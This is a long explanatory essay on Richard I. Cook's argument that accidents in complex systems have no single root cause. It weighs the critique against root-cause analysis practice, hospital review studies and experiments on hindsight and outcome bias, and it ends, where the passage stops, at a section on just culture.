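# Richard I. Cook's critique of root-cause analysis, hindsight bias and blaming operators

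## Richard Cook and how accidents are reviewed

Richard I. Cook, who died in 2022, was an anesthesiologist, software engineer and safety researcher. His best-known argument is that accidents in complex systems, such as hospitals, airlines and power plants, have no single root cause. He also argued that reviewers who know how an event ended tend to misjudge the people who had to act without that knowledge, and that "human error" is a label for something that still needs explaining. He developed many of these ideas with David Woods, an Ohio State University researcher who studies how people work with complicated machines.

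The dispute matters in practice because accident reviews so often attribute accidents to human error. Cook and Woods (1994), in *Operating at the Sharp End*, cited surveys that attributed between 70 and 82 percent of anesthetic incidents to the human element, and similar surveys in aviation that attributed more than 70 percent to crew error. Retraining people, binding them with stricter rules or handing their work to machines makes sense if people really are the weak part of these systems. But if the figures mostly reflect where reviewers stop looking, those remedies leave the other contributors to the accident in place.

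### Cook's career

Cook came to medicine from computing. According to his colleagues' obituary, Adaptive Capacity Labs' *The Career, Accomplishments, and Impact of Richard I. Cook* (2022), he graduated from Lawrence University in 1975, worked as a software engineer at Control Data Corporation, and earned an MD from the University of Cincinnati in 1986. He joined Ohio State's anesthesiology department as a researcher in 1987 and began working with Woods the next year. In 1994 he finished his residency and moved to the University of Chicago, where he set up a laboratory on people and technology in medicine. He sat on the founding board of the National Patient Safety Foundation, and in 2011 he dissented from an Institute of Medicine panel that he thought too weak on the dangers of badly designed hospital software. The next year the Royal Institute of Technology (KTH) in Stockholm appointed him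 to a chair and announced him as Sweden's first professor of patient safety. He left in 2015 and went back to Ohio State and to software, studying how engineers keep large internet services running. He then founded the consulting firm Adaptive Capacity Labs with one of those engineers, John Allspaw.

An episode from 1992 illustrates his research. Someone in the operating room called to tell him that "something interesting" was happening. He and his partners found a computerized infusion device, which pumps drugs into a patient at a set rate, still delivering medication although it was apparently switched off. The anesthesia team had acted quickly, and the drug was now running into a garbage can. According to Adaptive Capacity Labs, Cook spent the next 48 hours building an apparatus to show what the machine was doing behind its display, and he found many faults in its design.

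### How an ordinary review proceeds

Root-cause analysis (RCA) is a family of review methods that work back from an accident to its underlying causes and propose remedies. The Betsy Lehman Center, a Massachusetts state patient-safety agency, asks hospitals that use RCA what happened, why it happened and how to prevent it from happening again. A team typically collects the records, interviews the staff, puts the events in order and then asks "why" at each point where things departed from the plan. The simplest technique for that last step, which Toyota made popular, is to ask "why" about five times in a row.

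In an invented case, a patient receives ten times the intended dose of a painkiller, and a review team keeps asking why. The pump ran at 50 milliliters an hour instead of the ordered 5 because the nurse typed "5.0" and the decimal point did not register. The pump accepted that rate because it had no upper limit stored for the drug. The limit was missing because the pumps on that ward had not received the pharmacy's last update, and nobody noticed because nobody had the job of checking that updates arrived. The team names the missing duty as the root cause and recommends that the hospital assign it to someone.

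A team that stopped at the second answer would have written "nurse error" and recommended retraining. The technique doesn't specify where to stop, so that depends on the team's patience and on what its members think they can change. In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen, Cook and colleagues (1994) object to stopping at the person who made the error. They see an erroneous action as a symptom, and think an investigation should begin there.

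According to its *Sentinel Event Policy and Procedures*, the Joint Commission, a private body that accredits hospitals in the United States, has had a policy on "sentinel events" since 1996. These are serious events that harm a patient and are not caused mainly by the patient's illness. An accredited organization does not have to report them to the Joint Commission, but it must carry out a "comprehensive systematic analysis" of why the event occurred and then draw up a plan of corrective action. RCA is the most common way to meet this requirement, but other methods are also accepted.

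Other industries have comparable duties. Federal quality rules require operators of American nuclear plants to determine the cause of any significant fault and prevent it from recurring. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration requires plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals to investigate serious incidents and report the factors that contributed to them, rather than a single cause.

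Practitioners of RCA also criticize it. The National Patient Safety Foundation, on whose board Cook had sat, renamed the method "Root Cause Analysis and Action", or RCA2, to stress that an analysis prevents harm only if someone acts on it. The National Academy of Medicine's *Improving Root Causes Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm* describes the "inconsistent success" of the traditional process as background to that change.

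### Terms of the dispute

The nurse in the pump case worked at the sharp end, where people operate a system directly, as pilots, surgeons and control-room staff do. The blunt end consists of the managers, designers, suppliers and regulators who set those people's resources and constraints. In this case, it includes the pump's designers and whoever decided how the pharmacy would send out its updates. Both terms come from the British psychologist James Reason.

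The missing dose limit was a latent failure, which is a flaw in a system that causes no harm until it combines with other flaws. It could have been in the pump for years. Most latent failures look trivial beforehand. Cook and Woods give the examples of a burned-out indicator bulb on a seldom-used panel and a checklist that nobody revised after the equipment changed. Others are more serious. Before the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a maintenance error had disabled the emergency feedwater system, but this mattered only when the operators needed it. "Contributing factor" is a broader term for any condition or action that helped cause an accident, including both the nurse's typing and the missing limit.

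Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome, once it is known, as more predictable than it was. A reviewer who has read about the overdose finds the danger obvious from the pump's display. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge the same decision more harshly when it turned out badly, so the nurse's slip looks worse if the patient died than if a colleague caught it within a minute. Psychologists had demonstrated both biases in experiments before Cook wrote about them.

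### *How Complex Systems Fail*

Cook's most widely read statement of his views is *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998), a short essay of 18 numbered points, each a one-line claim followed by a paragraph. He first fit it onto two pages of card stock for easy reference, at a time when few people could look things up online. The copyright line also lists 1999 and 2000, and the later text fills about four pages. The subtitle refers to a "New Understanding of Patient Safety", but the first point also covers transportation and power generation, and the essay found readers far from medicine. They included software engineers, to whom Allspaw recommended it as "required reading" in *How Complex Systems Fail* (2009), a post on his blog, Kitchen Soap.

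Most of the points describe how such systems work on an ordinary day. The systems are hazardous by nature, have many layers of defense, and always run with some parts broken. Their operators have to maintain production while preventing accidents, and every action they take is a gamble, including the ones that succeed. On this account, operators keep creating safety as conditions change, and no organization can buy or install it.

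Three of the points carry the critique of accident reviews:

- Point 7: it is "fundamentally wrong" to attribute an accident to a root cause, because several contributors have to join before an accident can happen.
- Point 8: knowledge of the outcome biases any later assessment of how people performed, and is the main obstacle to investigating accidents.
- Point 15: remedies that aim to block "human error" do little to make further accidents less likely, and usually leave the system more complex than before.

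The essay makes assertions without data or a worked case. In its only two footnotes, Cook cites anthropological research on how societies assign causes and adds that hindsight affects all human thinking about the past. He ended the essay with a list of longer writings, most of them with Woods, where readers can find the evidence.

### The writings with Woods

*Operating at the Sharp End*, a 1994 chapter by Cook and Woods in a book on error in medicine, closely examines three real incidents: a heart attack around the time of emergency surgery for a blood clot, a dangerous fall in blood pressure to which a wrongly set-up infusion device probably contributed, and an anesthetist's decision, against policy, to commit all the available staff at once, leaving nobody free for a trauma case. For each incident, Cook and Woods ask what the practitioner knew, what the practitioner was paying attention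 to and which goals conflicted. They mention no trauma patient arriving in the third incident, and they ask the reader whether the decision would count as an error only if one had.

*Behind Human Error*, which Woods and Cook wrote with Leila Johannesen and Nadine Sarter for a US military ergonomics center, extended the analysis across industries and added a long discussion of clumsy computer design. It opens with a parable that Woods and colleagues offer as a picture of where the field stood, and that is unusually critical of their own side. An operator enters the wrong number and a machine blows up. Enlightened people arrive and blame the managers and designers, who protest that they could not have known the consequences either. A small voice then reminds the enlightened people that they too have the benefit of hindsight. They have no good answer, and they cannot show that their proposed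 fixes would be worth the money.

*A Tale of Two Stories*, a report by Cook and Woods (1998) with Charlotte Miller on a December 1997 workshop in Chicago, introduced two terms that safety researchers still use. A first story is the quick account that blames one person or cause, and a second story is the fuller account of the conditions behind the accident. The report compares notorious cases, such as a Florida operation on the wrong leg, with less famous problems that researchers had studied closely, such as bile duct injuries during keyhole gallbladder surgery.

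The 1999 chapter *Perspectives on Human Error*, by Woods and Cook, did the most to clarify the concepts. They point out that people use "human error" to mean either whatever shaped a person's behavior before the accident or a judgment that others make afterwards. For the first sense, they propose the principle of local rationality, that people act sensibly given their knowledge, attention and goals at the time. For the second, they define hindsight bias and outcome bias separately but admit in a footnote to using "hindsight bias" for both, which can mislead readers. In *The New Look at Error, Safety, and Failure*, a health care primer from the same year, Woods and Cook (1999) illustrate hindsight bias with an experiment that actually tests outcome bias, since judges rate identical conduct after hearing of a good or a bad result.

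The last work in the series, Woods and Cook's *Nine Steps to Move Forward from Error* (2002), is for organizations that have just had a public failure. It turns the research into maxims for people who have to decide what to change. A Brazilian teaching summary, UNESP's *9 Passos Para ir Além da Noção de Erro Humano*, lists them. The first two are to look for second stories and to escape hindsight bias. Later ones include studying how work is really done and checking what new weaknesses a planned change will create.

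### What they built on

Cook and Woods built on earlier work, which they cited extensively. They took the image of the sharp and blunt ends from Reason's 1990 work, along with his model of latent failures, which he compared to germs that live in a body without making it ill. The sociologist Charles Perrow had argued in 1984 that disasters in complex, tightly coupled systems, where trouble in one part spreads quickly to the next, grow out of small failures that coincide. Cook and Woods note that Perrow left the operating room off his chart of such systems, and they would place it somewhere between aircraft and nuclear plants. David Gaba's group at Stanford had already suggested in 1987 that anesthesia fails in the same way.

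Cook's critique of accident reviews owes most to Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer. Rasmussen argued that researchers should study normal behavior at work, because the same mental processes produce skilled actions and mistakes, and that investigators should treat an error as their starting point. In an earlier example, investigators of military air crashes had blamed pilots for misreading instruments and operating the wrong controls. Paul Fitts and Richard Jones studied the cockpits in 1947 and found that the layout of the displays and controls made those mistakes predictable, which gave designers something to fix.

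The idea that accidents have no single cause is also older than Cook's essay. In 1994, Woods and colleagues wrote that an incident has "no one clearly identifiable cause", and they credited the idea to Rasmussen and to John Senders and Neville Moray, two psychologists who studied error. In point 7, Cook goes further and claims that a single cause doesn't exist, not just that it is hard to identify.

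## Does an accident have a root cause?

Cook argues that an accident has no single root cause because dangerous systems have many layers of defense. The defenses he lists in *How Complex Systems Fail* include backup equipment, training, work rules and the practitioners themselves, who stop most of the trouble that gets past everything else. These defenses usually hold, so an accident requires several small failures to coincide. Each failure is necessary, since the defenses would have held without it, but only the whole set is sufficient. A reviewer who calls one of these failures the root cause therefore has no technical ground for the choice. Cook attributes the choice to a "social, cultural need to blame specific, localized forces or events".

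An Eastern Air Lines incident in May 1983 shows the pattern Cook has in mind. A jet flying from Miami to Nassau lost oil pressure in all three engines. Two stopped, and the third failed at about the time the crew landed safely. The night before, mechanics had replaced a part in each engine without the O-ring seals that keep oil from leaking. Woods and colleagues explain how this happened. The mechanics normally took the parts from their foreman's cabinet, with the seals already on. That night the cabinet was empty, and the parts from the stockroom had no seals. The light was poor. The mechanics ran the engines to check for leaks, but the work card didn't say for how long, and they stopped too soon. After eight earlier incidents with the same part, the Federal Aviation Administration had blamed individual mechanics rather than the airline's procedures, so the gaps in those procedures remained.

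Cook has two reasons to expect remedies of that kind to fail. The mix of latent failures in a system keeps changing as staff, equipment and procedures change, so the same combination is very unlikely to recur, and blocking it achieves little. The remedies also tend to add things such as checks, alarms or rules, which give the system more parts that can fail and more ways for trouble to spread. Woods and Cook (1998), in *Characteristics of Patient Safety*, add that closer ties between components create new forms of failure when an organization is short of resources. Neither text includes a count of how often remedies have made things worse.

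### The arithmetic of an overdose

Suppose, in a variant of the pump case, that a patient receives an overdose only if four conditions coincide on one shift: the pump has no upper limit for the drug, the order is easy to misread, the nurse types the wrong rate, and no colleague is free to check it. If each condition is present on 1 shift in 10, independently of the others, the overdose happens on 1 shift in 10,000 (1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10). Halving the frequency of any one condition would reduce the rate to 1 in 20,000, and removing any one completely would prevent this overdose, so the figures give no basis for calling one of the four the root cause.

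Suppose the hospital has 200 paths to an overdose, all equally likely. Removing a condition that appears in only one of them cuts expected overdoses by 0.5 percent, while removing one that 50 of them share cuts them by 25 percent, provided the remedy opens no new path. So Cook is right that a repair aimed at the last accident may do almost nothing. But removing one contributor can prevent fifty times as many overdoses as removing another, even though neither is the sole cause.

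Some factors also contribute to several conditions at once. If a permanent staff shortage has doubled both the typing errors and the missed checks, ending it halves both, and the rate on the original path falls by three quarters, to 1 in 40,000. Practitioners of RCA hope to find roughly this kind of factor when they keep asking why. On Cook's argument, they can still look for such factors but should not call the one they find the sole origin of the accident.

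### Are the contributors all necessary?

The 1994 book states without qualification that the disaster would not have happened if any contributing factor had been missing. This is false when either of two factors would have had the same effect without the other. Suppose that on the night of the overdose the second nurse was busy with another patient, and that the checking sheet also repeated the misread order, so her check would have passed the wrong rate anyway. Removing only one of these problems would not have prevented the overdose, so neither was necessary for it, but a review that left out both would be a poor one.

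In his 1965 paper "Causes and Conditions", the philosopher J. L. Mackie defined a cause in a way that covers such cases. In his example, experts attribute a house fire to a short circuit. The short circuit wasn't sufficient, because the fire also needed flammable material nearby and no working sprinkler. It also wasn't necessary for a fire, since an overturned stove could have started one. Mackie called the short circuit an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. The busy nurse and the faulty sheet both meet this definition, because each completes a set of conditions sufficient for the overdose.

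With this amendment, Cook's argument still rules out a single isolated cause, but it no longer implies that removing any one contributor would have prevented the accident. If the overdose needs the first three conditions plus at least one of the two checking problems, and each of the five is present on 1 shift in 10, it happens on 1.9 shifts in 10,000. Halving the frequency of one of the first three conditions halves the overdose rate. Halving the frequency of one checking problem cuts the rate by only about 24 percent, and eliminating that problem cuts it by about 47 percent. Contributors can therefore differ in importance even within a single accident.

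Cook's claim also depends on what counts as a contributor. If standing conditions such as the presence of oxygen count, every event has many necessary conditions, even the snapping of a shoelace, and the claim isn't specific to complex systems. If only failures count, it is an empirical claim about how well people have defended these systems, and one fault can bring down a system that has no defense against it. Woods and colleagues are more careful than Cook and call complex systems "relatively safe from single point failures". Their evidence is a set of well-known cases, including Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and a near miss at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant that involved about ten machine failures and several human errors. These cases show that disasters often have many contributors, but they can't show how often a single fault is enough because they aren't a sample of all accidents.

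### Why people pick one cause

Cook's claim that the choice of a cause is social has some experimental support, though the experiments also suggest that the choice is useful. In "Cause and Norm" (2009), the philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe argue that people tend to pick as the cause whichever factor departs from a norm. They gave readers a story in which a patient can receive a drug only if both a pharmacist and a senior doctor sign for it. The pharmacist signs properly, but the doctor signs despite a hospital policy against using the drug for that condition, and the patient recovers. Readers were more willing to say that the doctor's decision caused the recovery than that the pharmacist's did.

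A need to blame someone for the outcome can't explain that answer, because the outcome was good. Hitchcock and Knobe found the same pattern with a machine that short-circuits when two wires touch its battery, though only one is supposed to. People say the misplaced wire caused the short circuit. Hitchcock and Knobe argue that picking the abnormal factor is useful because it directs attention to something worth changing.

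If they are right, a reviewer who names one cause may be making a practical suggestion rather than looking for a culprit. But naming one cause can still mislead, because organizations write far more explicit rules for the sharp end than for the blunt end, and so the most visible departure from a norm will often be an operator's. The Eastern mechanics had initialed a step on the work card that they hadn't carried out, while nobody had broken a comparable rule by leaving the length of the engine test unspecified.

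Woods and colleagues had already given a similar account, milder than Cook's point 7. They note that people don't normally call oxygen the cause of a fire started by a dropped cigarette, but would if the fire broke out in a laboratory that had deliberately excluded oxygen. What we call the cause depends on what we compare the accident with and why we are asking. A lawyer who wants to know who should pay will look for a person or organization at fault, while someone who wants a more reliable system will look at its design and management. Woods and colleagues also give reasons for stopping at the operator that have little to do with blame. An operator is nearly always close to the accident, and an investigator who traces causes further back has to reconstruct what that person saw and thought, which is difficult even without the effects of hindsight.

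### The defense of root-cause analysis

A defender of RCA can accept most of this. If every factor was necessary, fixing any one of them would have prevented the accident, so it makes sense to fix whichever is cheapest or easiest to change. Allspaw got this reply when he restated Cook's argument for software engineers in Kitchen Soap's *Each necessary, but only jointly sufficient*. One reader wrote that his colleagues always told him the failure wouldn't have happened if they had done a certain thing, so not doing it was the root cause. The reader answered that one action that would have prevented a disaster is not the same as one cause. He is right, but his colleagues could stop using the word "cause" and still make the repair.

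The defender can also say that Cook is attacking a version of RCA that competent practitioners had already abandoned. Another reader, Bill Wilson, recalled that when he trained in the nuclear industry in about 1994, his instructors told him to expect two or three root causes for any problem and to look for contributing causes as well. His first large investigation found only one root cause. The supplier of some faulty software had focused so heavily on testing for unintended changes that it neglected to check whether the intended changes worked. Wilson said the same weakness had caused trouble several times in the previous few years. This is one engineer's recollection in a blog comment, but a weakness shared by several failures is the kind of finding that would justify the method.

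The fullest official statement of this position is the National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2 Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm* (2015). It concedes that the term "root cause analysis" is misleading because it implies one root cause, but keeps the term mainly because a new name could cause confusion. It tells teams to keep looking for contributing factors after they find the first. It also bars them from giving "human error" as a root cause, because if one well-trained person made an error in normal conditions, others will make it too.

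RCA2 puts most of its weight on the choice of remedy. It ranks remedies by how little they depend on people remembering to do the right thing:

| Strength | Examples in the guidance |
|---|---|
| Stronger | Connectors that fit only the correct tube; one model of medication pump throughout the hospital; fewer steps in a process |
| Intermediate | Checklists; software alerts for drug interactions; extra staff at busy times |
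| Weaker | Training; new policies; warning labels; double checks |

Under the guidance, every review should produce at least one stronger or intermediate action, and the hospital should name one person to carry out each action and measure whether it was done or worked. Hospitals should also prioritize hazards by the possible harm and its probability, so that they can act before a patient is hurt.

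This answers part of Cook's objection about complexity. Several of the weaker remedies are the additions he warns about, while removing steps or using a single type of pump makes a system simpler. But other recommended remedies, such as software alerts and having two nurses calculate the same dose, add parts. The guidance does less to address another criticism. *Root Cause Analysis*, a US government primer on patient safety, warns that labeling even several factors as causes can draw attention to particular gaps in the defenses and hide how the layers of the system work together.

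The defense also has a weakness on its own terms, because the easiest factor to fix may belong to one path in 200, and a team that studies one accident at a time can't tell. Wilson recognized the testing problem as important because it had happened before. Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2017), in *The problem with root cause analysis*, make a similar point about hospitals. They think the focus on single incidents leads organizations to spend money on preventing very rare events, and they recommend analyzing many incidents together.

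### What hospital reviews recommend

The best-known evidence on what RCA produces comes from *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017). The paper examined all 302 RCAs that a 750-bed teaching hospital in New York State carried out between 2001 and 2008 on incidents it had to report to the state. A typical team had six to eight members and met once or twice. Only 106 of the reviews proposed any solutions. The most common kinds were training (20 percent), changes to a process (19.6 percent) and reminders of existing policy (15.2 percent). The abstract gives a total of 731 solutions and the results section gives 499. The lower number fits the paper's stated average of 4.7 per review, but because of the discrepancy the percentages are best treated as approximate.

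Surgical teams kept leaving sponges and other objects inside patients throughout the period, although the hospital reviewed each case. After one case, the team wrote that "our counting policy is effective as written despite this occurrence", listed human error as a factor and proposed to re-emphasize the policy at staff meetings. Kellogg and colleagues think such events recur because the remedies are weak. That is plausible, but they had no comparison hospital and no estimate of how many objects surgeons would have left behind without the reviews. They also note that no trial had tested whether RCA or its remedies work.

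Peerally and colleagues describe a surgeon at a large hospital who implanted the wrong lens in a cataract patient after an assistant had brought a second lens into the operating room. The RCA listed the presence of two lenses and a failed double check as causes. The hospital responded with a protocol that made the surgeon responsible for choosing the lens, a training program, better documentation and a poster about double checks. A year later a different surgeon chose the wrong lens for a different patient.

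As Cook's essay predicts, the second accident wasn't identical to the first and got past the new measures by a different route. But it was the same kind of accident, and the first review had identified a condition, the extra lens, that many such accidents could share. The measures that Peerally and colleagues list did nothing to keep extra lenses out of the room. So the case counts against the choice of remedy at least as much as against the search for causes.

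Most of the other problems that Peerally and colleagues describe also concern how RCA is done. Hospitals usually rely on local staff, while other hazardous industries use expert investigators. Teams work to tight deadlines and may settle on a cause that suits everyone and that the organization can fix. They have no control over suppliers of drugs and equipment. Estimates of how many recommendations hospitals carry out range from 45 to 70 percent. Peerally and colleagues still call RCA "a promising approach". Only the first of their eight problems, that the name encourages a search for a single cause, is an objection to the idea itself. The New York reviews suggest that even this problem is not universal, since a team that proposes four or five solutions is probably not looking for just one cause.

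Research on mental health care comes closer to an objection in principle. *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations*, a review of studies of community services, reports that investigators there rarely find root causes and that some researchers consider RCA unsuited to rare and complex events such as suicide. Yet Louch, Macrae and colleagues (2025), in *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From*, summarize a study of 48 suicide investigations in which all but six of the reports identified a root cause. Investigators may have named causes because the method called for them, but this can't be checked from the summary.

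### England's change of method

England has since tried dropping the idea. Its Serious Incident Framework, which the National Health Service (NHS) introduced in 2010 and updated in 2015, recommended RCA and required an investigation of every serious incident. The NHS published its replacement, the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework, in August 2022. According to *The Patient Safety Incident Response 5 Years On* (Couto and Welch, 2026), the new framework became mandatory from autumn 2023 for NHS trusts, the organizations that run hospitals and other services. Trusts now investigate fewer incidents in depth, and choose them according to national requirements and local priorities. Investigators look at how six parts of a work system interact: people, tasks, tools, physical surroundings, the organization and outside influences such as regulation.

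Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues (2026), in *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking*, compared reports from before and after the change at one large mental health trust. The sample was seven RCA reports, chosen at random from the 28 completed in 2022, and all seven of the new reports from 2024. Two researchers scored each report from 0 to 2 on eight questions about its quality. The average rose from 1.09 to 1.73, with the clearest gains in patient and family involvement, use of a systems approach and quality of recommendations. Scores also rose for avoiding the language of blame and for treating human error as a symptom, but those differences could easily be due to chance in such a small sample. The scoring tool measures features that are part of the new framework, so some improvement was likely.

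The remedies changed much less. In both sets of reports, most were administrative controls, such as procedures and reminders, which are the least effective category. Reinforcing an existing policy or standard made up 16 percent of the solutions in the RCA reports and 19 percent in the new ones, and training rose from 7 to 10 percent. The only two changes to the physical environment came from RCA reports. The new reports also proposed far more solutions, about 19 each compared with 8, which is a concern if safeguards add complexity, as Cook argues.

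Abandoning the belief in a single cause didn't produce stronger remedies at this trust, which suggests that the strength of remedies depends more on what investigators have the authority, money and expertise to change. Fourteen reports from one organization are too few to establish this, and Challinor and colleagues compared documents, not rates of harm. Louch and colleagues are part of the Response Study, a larger research program that is evaluating the new framework as trusts adopt it. To test Cook's idea itself, researchers would have to compare how many patients are harmed after well-conducted RCAs and after well-conducted systems investigations.

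## Can reviewers judge operators fairly after an accident?

Even a review that finds many contributors to an accident has to describe what the operators did, and often someone has to decide whether to discipline them. Woods and Cook think reviewers make mistakes here partly because they confuse the two meanings of "human error". In one of their examples, the astronomer Nevil Maskelyne fired his assistant, Kinnebrook, in 1796 because Kinnebrook's observations didn't match his own. Another astronomer, Friedrich Bessel, later studied the task, which required observers to combine the beat of a pendulum clock with what they saw at a hairline in the telescope. He found that astronomers in general differed widely from one another.

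Maskelyne blamed one man, his assistant Kinnebrook, after the event, while Bessel studied the processes that shape anyone's performance at the task. Firing Kinnebrook did not make the task any easier, and astronomers became more precise only by redesigning their tools and methods.

Accident statistics often blur the two meanings. Read, Shorrock and colleagues note in *State of science* (2021) that the American road safety agency assigns 94 percent of crashes to the driver, which the press has taken to mean that human error causes 94 percent of serious accidents. Assigning a crash to a driver is a judgment of Maskelyne's kind, and a car designer can't learn from it why drivers make those mistakes.

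### Wrong levers in the cockpit

In 1942 the US Army's aviation medicine laboratory hired a psychologist, Alphonse Chapanis, who investigated why B-17 bombers so often crashed on landing. According to Read and colleagues, he found that the switches for the flaps and the landing gear were identical and side by side. Busy pilots who meant to move the flaps were retracting the wheels. Chapanis put a small rubber wheel on one control and a wedge on the other so pilots could tell them apart by touch.

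Fitts and Jones took the same approach on a larger scale. They used interviews and written reports to study 460 errors in operating aircraft controls, according to the Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (2022). In a companion report, *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947), they analyzed 270 errors in reading instruments, collected by asking pilots to describe an error in detail. *Pilot Error Causes Most Air Crashes*, a newspaper account of the Air Force research, attributed half of the reported control errors to operating the wrong control. Fitts and Jones wrote that practically all pilots, whatever their experience or skill, sometimes made such errors, so hiring better pilots wouldn't have solved the problem.

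The pilots chose which errors to report, so the study couldn't show how often each kind occurred, but designers could act on its findings without knowing that. Woods and Cook make a similarly limited claim for error research, that it is often good at predicting what kind of error people will make but poor at predicting when or how often. They also point out that pilots usually caught their mistakes in time. An investigator who stopped at "pilot error" would have missed both the layout and how pilots recovered.

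### Local rationality and the Dryden crash

Woods and Cook derive the principle of local rationality from Herbert Simon's work on the limits of human reasoning. Under this principle, an investigator explains an error by reconstructing the situation as the operator saw it, including what the operator knew, was paying attention to and was trying to achieve. An action that was rational in this sense may still have broken a rule or been a mistake.

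Reviewers who know the outcome tend to make three false assumptions. They assume that people who showed some piece of knowledge elsewhere must have thought of it during the accident. They assume that if information was physically available, people must have grasped its significance. And they assume that the goal that proved critical was obviously the most important one at the time.

Woods and Cook use as an example the crash of an Air Ontario jet at Dryden, Ontario, in March 1989, which killed 24 of the 69 people on board. The first story was pilot error: the captain took off with ice on the wings. The second story, which filled four volumes of an official inquiry, begins before the plane reached Dryden. The plane could not carry both all the waiting passengers and enough fuel to reach its destination. The captain chose to leave some passengers behind, but the company overruled him, removed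 fuel instead and scheduled a refueling stop at Dryden. The plane's auxiliary power unit was broken and Dryden had no equipment for restarting jet engines, so the crew had to keep the engines running. Safety rules forbade de-icing with an engine running. Freezing precipitation began, and the plane lost more time waiting for another aircraft to land.

On the first assumption, the captain, like any airline pilot, could have explained in a classroom that ice was deadly, but people often fail to apply what they know when a situation doesn't prompt them to. The airline was also new to jets and gave its crews little guidance. On the second, the ice was visible, but information available on the plane didn't necessarily reach the cockpit. The inquiry heard that two off-duty airline pilots among the passengers had noticed snow on the wings and hadn't told the crew. On the third, safety plainly mattered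 more than the schedule, but at the time, refusing to take off would have stranded a full plane, cost the airline money and perhaps brought the captain a penalty.

This makes the takeoff easier to understand, but it doesn't show that the captain was right to attempt it. He could have stayed on the ground and accepted the consequences. Investigators used local rationality to decide which questions to ask about his thinking, but he died in the crash, so no one can confirm what he noticed or had in mind.

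### What the experiments measured

The evidence that outcomes distort judgment comes from two lines of research, which Woods and Cook often group as "hindsight bias". In the first, Baruch Fischhoff (1975) gave 100 students an account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas and asked them how likely each of four outcomes had been. He divided the students into five groups and told four of the groups, each with a different outcome, how the war had ended. Students who heard no outcome gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average, and those who heard that the British had won gave it 57 percent. In a second experiment, he asked people to answer as if they did not know the result, and the reported outcome still raised their estimates of its likelihood.

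Later studies have also found hindsight bias. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people online and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004) combined 95 studies in a meta-analysis and found an average of 0.39. With an effect of 0.39, the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65 percent of people who don't.

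Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988) tested outcome bias by asking students to rate other people's decisions. In one case, a surgeon went ahead with a risky heart operation, and the patient either recovered or died. Students rated the decision as better when the patient recovered, although both versions gave the same information about the risks. Most of the students they asked agreed that the outcome shouldn't count. The first of the five experiments had only 20 participants, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated it with 692 and found an effect of about 0.8 standard deviations.

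Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney (1991) ran the experiment closest to a real accident review. They took 21 cases in which patients had suffered harm under anesthesia and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They asked 112 practicing anesthesiologists to judge the care by their own sense of reasonable and prudent practice. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one cut the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28. The effect was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

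Woods and Cook slightly overstate this study's result when they write that the judges "consistently" rated care as substandard after bad outcomes and as adequate after neutral ones. Six pairs showed no clear effect, and every patient in the study came to some harm. Even so, the effect is large enough to change the conclusion of many reviews, and it occurred among professionals judging their own specialty.

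Warning people about hindsight bias doesn't remove it. Asking them to explain how things could have turned out differently works better. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, describe an experiment in which clinicians gave a reason why each of several competing diagnoses might have been true, which reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. They recommend stopping at two or three alternatives, because people who struggle to think of more may conclude that the actual outcome was inevitable. It is less clear whether expertise helps. An early meta-analysis found less bias among experts, but a 2004 meta-analysis, with more studies and a stricter definition of expertise, found no relationship between expertise and bias.

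### When hindsight is good evidence

In *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that people are often right to revise their view of the past once they know how things turned out. One reason is that reviewers seldom have all the evidence that the people on the spot had. A veteran railroad worker, for example, has seen things that no briefing document conveys, and a derailment suggests that some of them pointed to danger. Another reason is that even reviewers who have all the evidence are often unsure what it implied, and the outcome suggests which interpretation was correct.

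Suppose a reviewer of the Dryden crash can't tell how serious the signs of ice were. She thinks they were equally likely to imply a 30 percent risk of crashing or a 2 percent risk, so her estimate of the risk is 16 percent. A crash is 15 times as likely on the first reading, so once she learns that the plane crashed, she should give that reading a probability of about 94 percent. Her estimate of the risk should then rise to about 28 percent. Raising it to 60 percent would be going too far, since neither reading puts the risk above 30 percent.

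Hedden accepts that people can shift their views too far in this way, or for bad reasons such as protecting their self-esteem. But he argues that if much of the shift is reasonable, hiding outcomes from jurors or training people to resist hindsight could make their judgments less accurate.

His argument is stronger for how dangerous the situation was than for what the operator knew about the danger. In a footnote he extends it to the operator's beliefs, arguing that people usually believe roughly what their evidence supports. Woods and Cook deny this for people under pressure, who may miss a signal in plain view. The argument also does little to excuse the anesthesiologists, because whether an injury was permanent is weak evidence about the quality of care and hardly justifies a 30-point swing.

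Witnesses may also misremember how strongly they expected an accident. *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias*, a blog post, argues that people who trust their own judgment but aren't sure how strongly they expected an event should conclude, after it happens, that they expected it more than they had thought. A reader objected that the earlier expectation is a fixed fact about the past, which is true, but people can still be uncertain about it. A nurse may therefore sincerely report a sense of foreboding that she didn't have. Notes and recordings from before the accident are safer evidence than her memory.

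### Just culture and the substitution test

Even an unbiased reviewer would sometimes find that a person had behaved badly. James Reason, whose model of latent failures Cook and Woods adopted, thought that a "no-blame" culture was neither feasible nor desirable, because a small share of unsafe acts are egregious and deserve sanctions. He proposed a just culture, in which people can report problems safely but know where the line is between acceptable and unacceptable conduct.

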